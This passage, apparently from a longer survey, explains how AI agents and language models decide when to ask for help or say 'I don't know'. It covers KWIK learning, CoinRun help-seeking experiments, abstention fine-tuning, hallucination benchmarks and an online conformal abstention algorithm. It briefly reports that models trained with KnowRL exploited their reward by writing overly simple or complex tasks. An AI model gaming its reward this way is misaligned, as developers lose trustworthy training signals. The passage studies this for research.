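In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agents trained without an expert, then had to decide when to hand control to one in unfamiliar tasks. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a program trained directly on the test tasks with access to the expert. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the simple rules the methods use to decide when to ask.

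The agents in these experiments don't learn from the help they receive, so the experiments test the detection of unfamiliar situations, not the whole algorithm of Plaut and colleagues. Detection remains unsolved in newer CoinRun experiments by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut describes, where the mentor keeps control until the end of the level. Two established types of detector did no better than choosing levels at random and asking at the start. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so that the longer the agent goes without finding the coin, the more likely it is to have asked for help. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the agent's mistaken goal were dangerous, help that came after a long failed attempt could be too late.

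## Language models that say "I don't know"

In the CoinRun experiments, agents often failed to ask for help when they needed it. A language model can fail in a similar way, producing a fluent wrong answer instead of "I don't know" when asked for a fact it can't supply.

To meet the KWIK requirement, a language model would have to be accurate whenever it answers, abstain no more than a fixed number of times in total, and learn from the correct answer after each abstention.

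### What a deployed model lacks

Most deployed models don't learn from corrections in this way. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and developers usually keep them fixed once the model is in use. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. What users tell the model after its release doesn't change its weights.

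A correction stays in the current conversation, where the model can use it, but the next user starts a new conversation without it. If 10,000 people ask a question on which the model abstains, it may abstain every time, whereas a KWIK learner given exact labels would abstain on that question once.

A developer could store the corrections in a database and have the model look them up. This is memorization, so the bound on abstentions would be far too large to be useful. Retraining the model on the corrections might also help with related questions, but the known finite KWIK bounds cover much simpler classes than large neural networks.

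The accuracy requirement is just as hard to meet. Unlike enumeration, a language model can't guarantee that an answer is correct. It provides only estimates, such as the probability it assigns to its answer or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time.

Many tests also encourage guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average, while an abstention adds nothing. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* that such scoring can't distinguish a model that invents answers from one that says it doesn't know.

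### Training a model to abstain

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to improve two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without external labels. Each model wrote tasks that it classified as feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judged each task's feasibility eight times and received a reward equal to the share of judgments that matched the majority.

After 30 rounds, Llama's judgments of its own tasks were consistent 43.0% of the time, up from 33.6%, and Qwen's were consistent 48.3% of the time, up from 39.2%. Kale and Dhami also tested the models on 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from an existing dataset. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama and from 62.2 to 68.3 for Qwen.

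The reward depends on agreement, not accuracy, so eight identical wrong judgments earn the maximum. The models also learned to exploit the reward by writing tasks that were too simple or too complex, and Kale and Dhami had to filter these tasks out. Neither measure separates wrong answers from needless abstentions, so it's unclear how much either type of error changed.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses the correctness of a model's answers to decide when it should express doubt. The researchers had Llama 3.2-3B answer each training question five times and used another model to check the answers. They then fine-tuned Llama, training it further on a smaller set of examples. If all five answers to a question had been wrong, they added an "I don't know" marker to the correct answer in its training example. Questions that Llama had always answered correctly counted six times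 as much in training as those it had always answered wrongly.

The fine-tuned model still answers when it adds the marker, but a user can treat a marked answer as an abstention. The researchers compared their method with R-Tuning, an earlier method that only divides training questions into known and unknown. Their published rates imply the following results per 100 questions.

| Questions | Method | Correct, unmarked | Correct, needlessly marked | Wrong, marked | Wrong, unmarked |
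|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Knowledge-weighted | 26 | 3 | 40 | 31 |
| General | R-Tuning | 15 | 15 | 62 | 7 |
| Medical | Knowledge-weighted | 15 | 4 | 41 | 40 |
| Medical | R-Tuning | 5 | 15 | 72 | 8 |
| Science | Knowledge-weighted | 60 | 2 | 8 | 29 |
| Science | R-Tuning | 36 | 29 | 26 | 9 |

The new method marks far fewer correct answers, but it also leaves many more wrong answers unmarked. On general questions, it avoids about 12 needless markers per 100 questions but leaves 23 more wrong answers unmarked. If marked wrong answers do no harm, it is the better choice only when a needless marker is at least about twice as bad as an unmarked wrong answer, or about three times as bad for medical questions.

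The rule for adding markers explains many of the unmarked errors. A question that Llama answered correctly only once in five tries gets no marker. Based on Llama's answers before fine-tuning, even a model that followed the rule perfectly would give unmarked wrong answers to about 21% of the general questions.

### Wrong answers and needless abstentions in newer models

In August 2026, Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that the models were unlikely to answer correctly. The models had no search tools and could not reason at length before replying. Half the questions had correct answers that a model might know, and were about obscure facts or about events after its training data ended. The other half were about invented people and things, or about documents with the relevant value blacked out.

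| Model | Abstained or hedged | Correct without hedging | Wrong without hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 7% | 65% |

These error rates don't apply to ordinary questions, most of which are much easier. They are also probably too high. A program sorted the replies, and two people who independently classified a sample of 560 found many more abstentions and hedges than it did. In that sample, the program overstated the share of unhedged wrong answers by about 15 percentage points on average. It undercounted abstentions and hedges less for the Claude models than for the others, so the real gap between the two groups is probably smaller. The four Claude models in the test still ranked highest under the human labels.

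To check for needless abstentions, Şenol and colleagues put the missing values back into some of the documents. The models then answered correctly 99.2% of the time, so needless abstentions and wrong answers together made up less than 1% of replies. This shows only that the models rarely abstain when the document contains the answer. The study had no comparable test for obscure facts or recent events.

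Newer frontier models also vary in how readily they abstain. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, without web access, had a net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in 41 subject areas. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The older Mythos 5 scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

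Models with the same net score can make very different numbers of errors. A model that answers 57% of questions correctly and abstains on the rest scores 0.57. So does one that answers every question, getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, which is a much weaker standard than KWIK accuracy.

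A model can also know more facts than its competitors without being good at recognizing what it doesn't know. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but ranked 15th on a measure of how well models admit ignorance instead of answering wrongly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on a newer version of the test, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. Accuracy counts only correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish errors from abstentions.

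AA-Omniscience doesn't measure needless abstentions either. When a model abstains, the test doesn't check whether it would have answered correctly.

### Learning a threshold from feedback

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and learns when to withhold its answers. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) gives an algorithm that keeps the share of wrong answers close to a chosen target α, even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing the system's earlier replies.

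1. It gets a draft answer from the language model and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can be based on how well five sampled answers agree.
2. It picks a threshold at random from a fixed list, favoring thresholds with lower estimated losses so far.
3. If the confidence score is at least as high as the threshold, it shows the answer, and the user responds with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
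4. If the score is lower, it replies "I don't know" and learns nothing about whether the draft was correct.
5. It updates the estimated losses.

A user's rating of one answer provides information about many thresholds. If the user gives a thumbs-down to an answer with a confidence score of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same mistake. With 1,000 possible thresholds, using this information reduces the regret bound by a factor of about 32 compared with updating only the chosen threshold.

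With this feedback, the algorithm learns from its answers instead of its abstentions, the reverse of KWIK. It also learns less each time than a KWIK learner does, because a thumbs-down shows that an answer was wrong but doesn't reveal the right one.

### How the algorithm controls the error rate

The algorithm assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, λ to a wrong answer and 1 + αλ to an abstention, up to a common scale factor. For a run of T questions, λ is √T. With α = 0.1 and 15,000 questions, the loss is about 122 for a wrong answer and about 13 for an abstention. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the total loss only if fewer than about 11% of the additional answers are wrong.

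The proof compares the algorithm with a threshold of 1, which always abstains because every confidence score is below 1. The algorithm's total loss can exceed that of always abstaining by at most its regret. Let A be the number of answers it gives, W the number of wrong ones and H the number of possible thresholds. With high probability,

W − αA = O(√(T ln H))

If the algorithm keeps answering a fixed share of questions, the amount by which its error rate exceeds α shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, although the algorithm may then have to abstain much more often.

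Lee and colleagues simulated a conversation in which one model put 15,000 questions about a series of passages to GPT-5.4. With a target of α = 0.1, about 11% of the answers given were wrong by the end, compared with about 19% when GPT-5.4 answered every question.

Suppose the algorithm abstained on a fifth of those questions, or 3,000. About 1,320 of its 12,000 answers were then wrong. Without abstention, GPT-5.4 would have given about 2,850 wrong answers.

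The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than this. With 1,000 thresholds, δ = 0.05 and the same number of abstentions, it only guarantees an error rate of at most about 23%, which is higher than the rate without abstention. With 1.5 million questions, the bound falls to about 11.3%.

### Why an error rate differs from a KWIK bound

The longer run has a better guarantee but makes many more errors. If the algorithm still abstains on a fifth of 1.5 million questions and meets its 10% target exactly, it gives 120,000 wrong answers and abstains 300,000 times. A KWIK bound on abstentions would be the same for both runs.

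The theorem doesn't limit abstentions, and a system that never answers would meet the error target. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a random number half the time. The algorithm still brought the error rate toward the target, but only by abstaining more.

An overall error rate can also hide much higher rates on some kinds of question. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of trivia and search questions, one harder than the other, again with a target of 10%. About 16–21% of answers to the harder questions were wrong, compared with 5–7% for the easier ones. In random mixes of 60,000 questions, GPT-5.4's overall error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions were from the harder set and 13.8% when four fifths were. A medical service that received mostly easy questions about opening hours and a few hard ones about drug doses could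 therefore meet its target while getting many of the doses wrong.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the feedback. In most of the experiments, a smaller language model judged the answers instead of users. Its judgments differed from human ones on about 8% of a sample of answers, which is a large discrepancy when the target error rate is only 10%.

Finally, the algorithm changes the threshold but does not add missing facts to the model. Suppose the model's draft answer to a question is wrong and has a confidence score of 0.3, while the threshold stays near 0.6. If 10,000 users ask that question, the system abstains 10,000 times. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would give every user the wrong answer instead.
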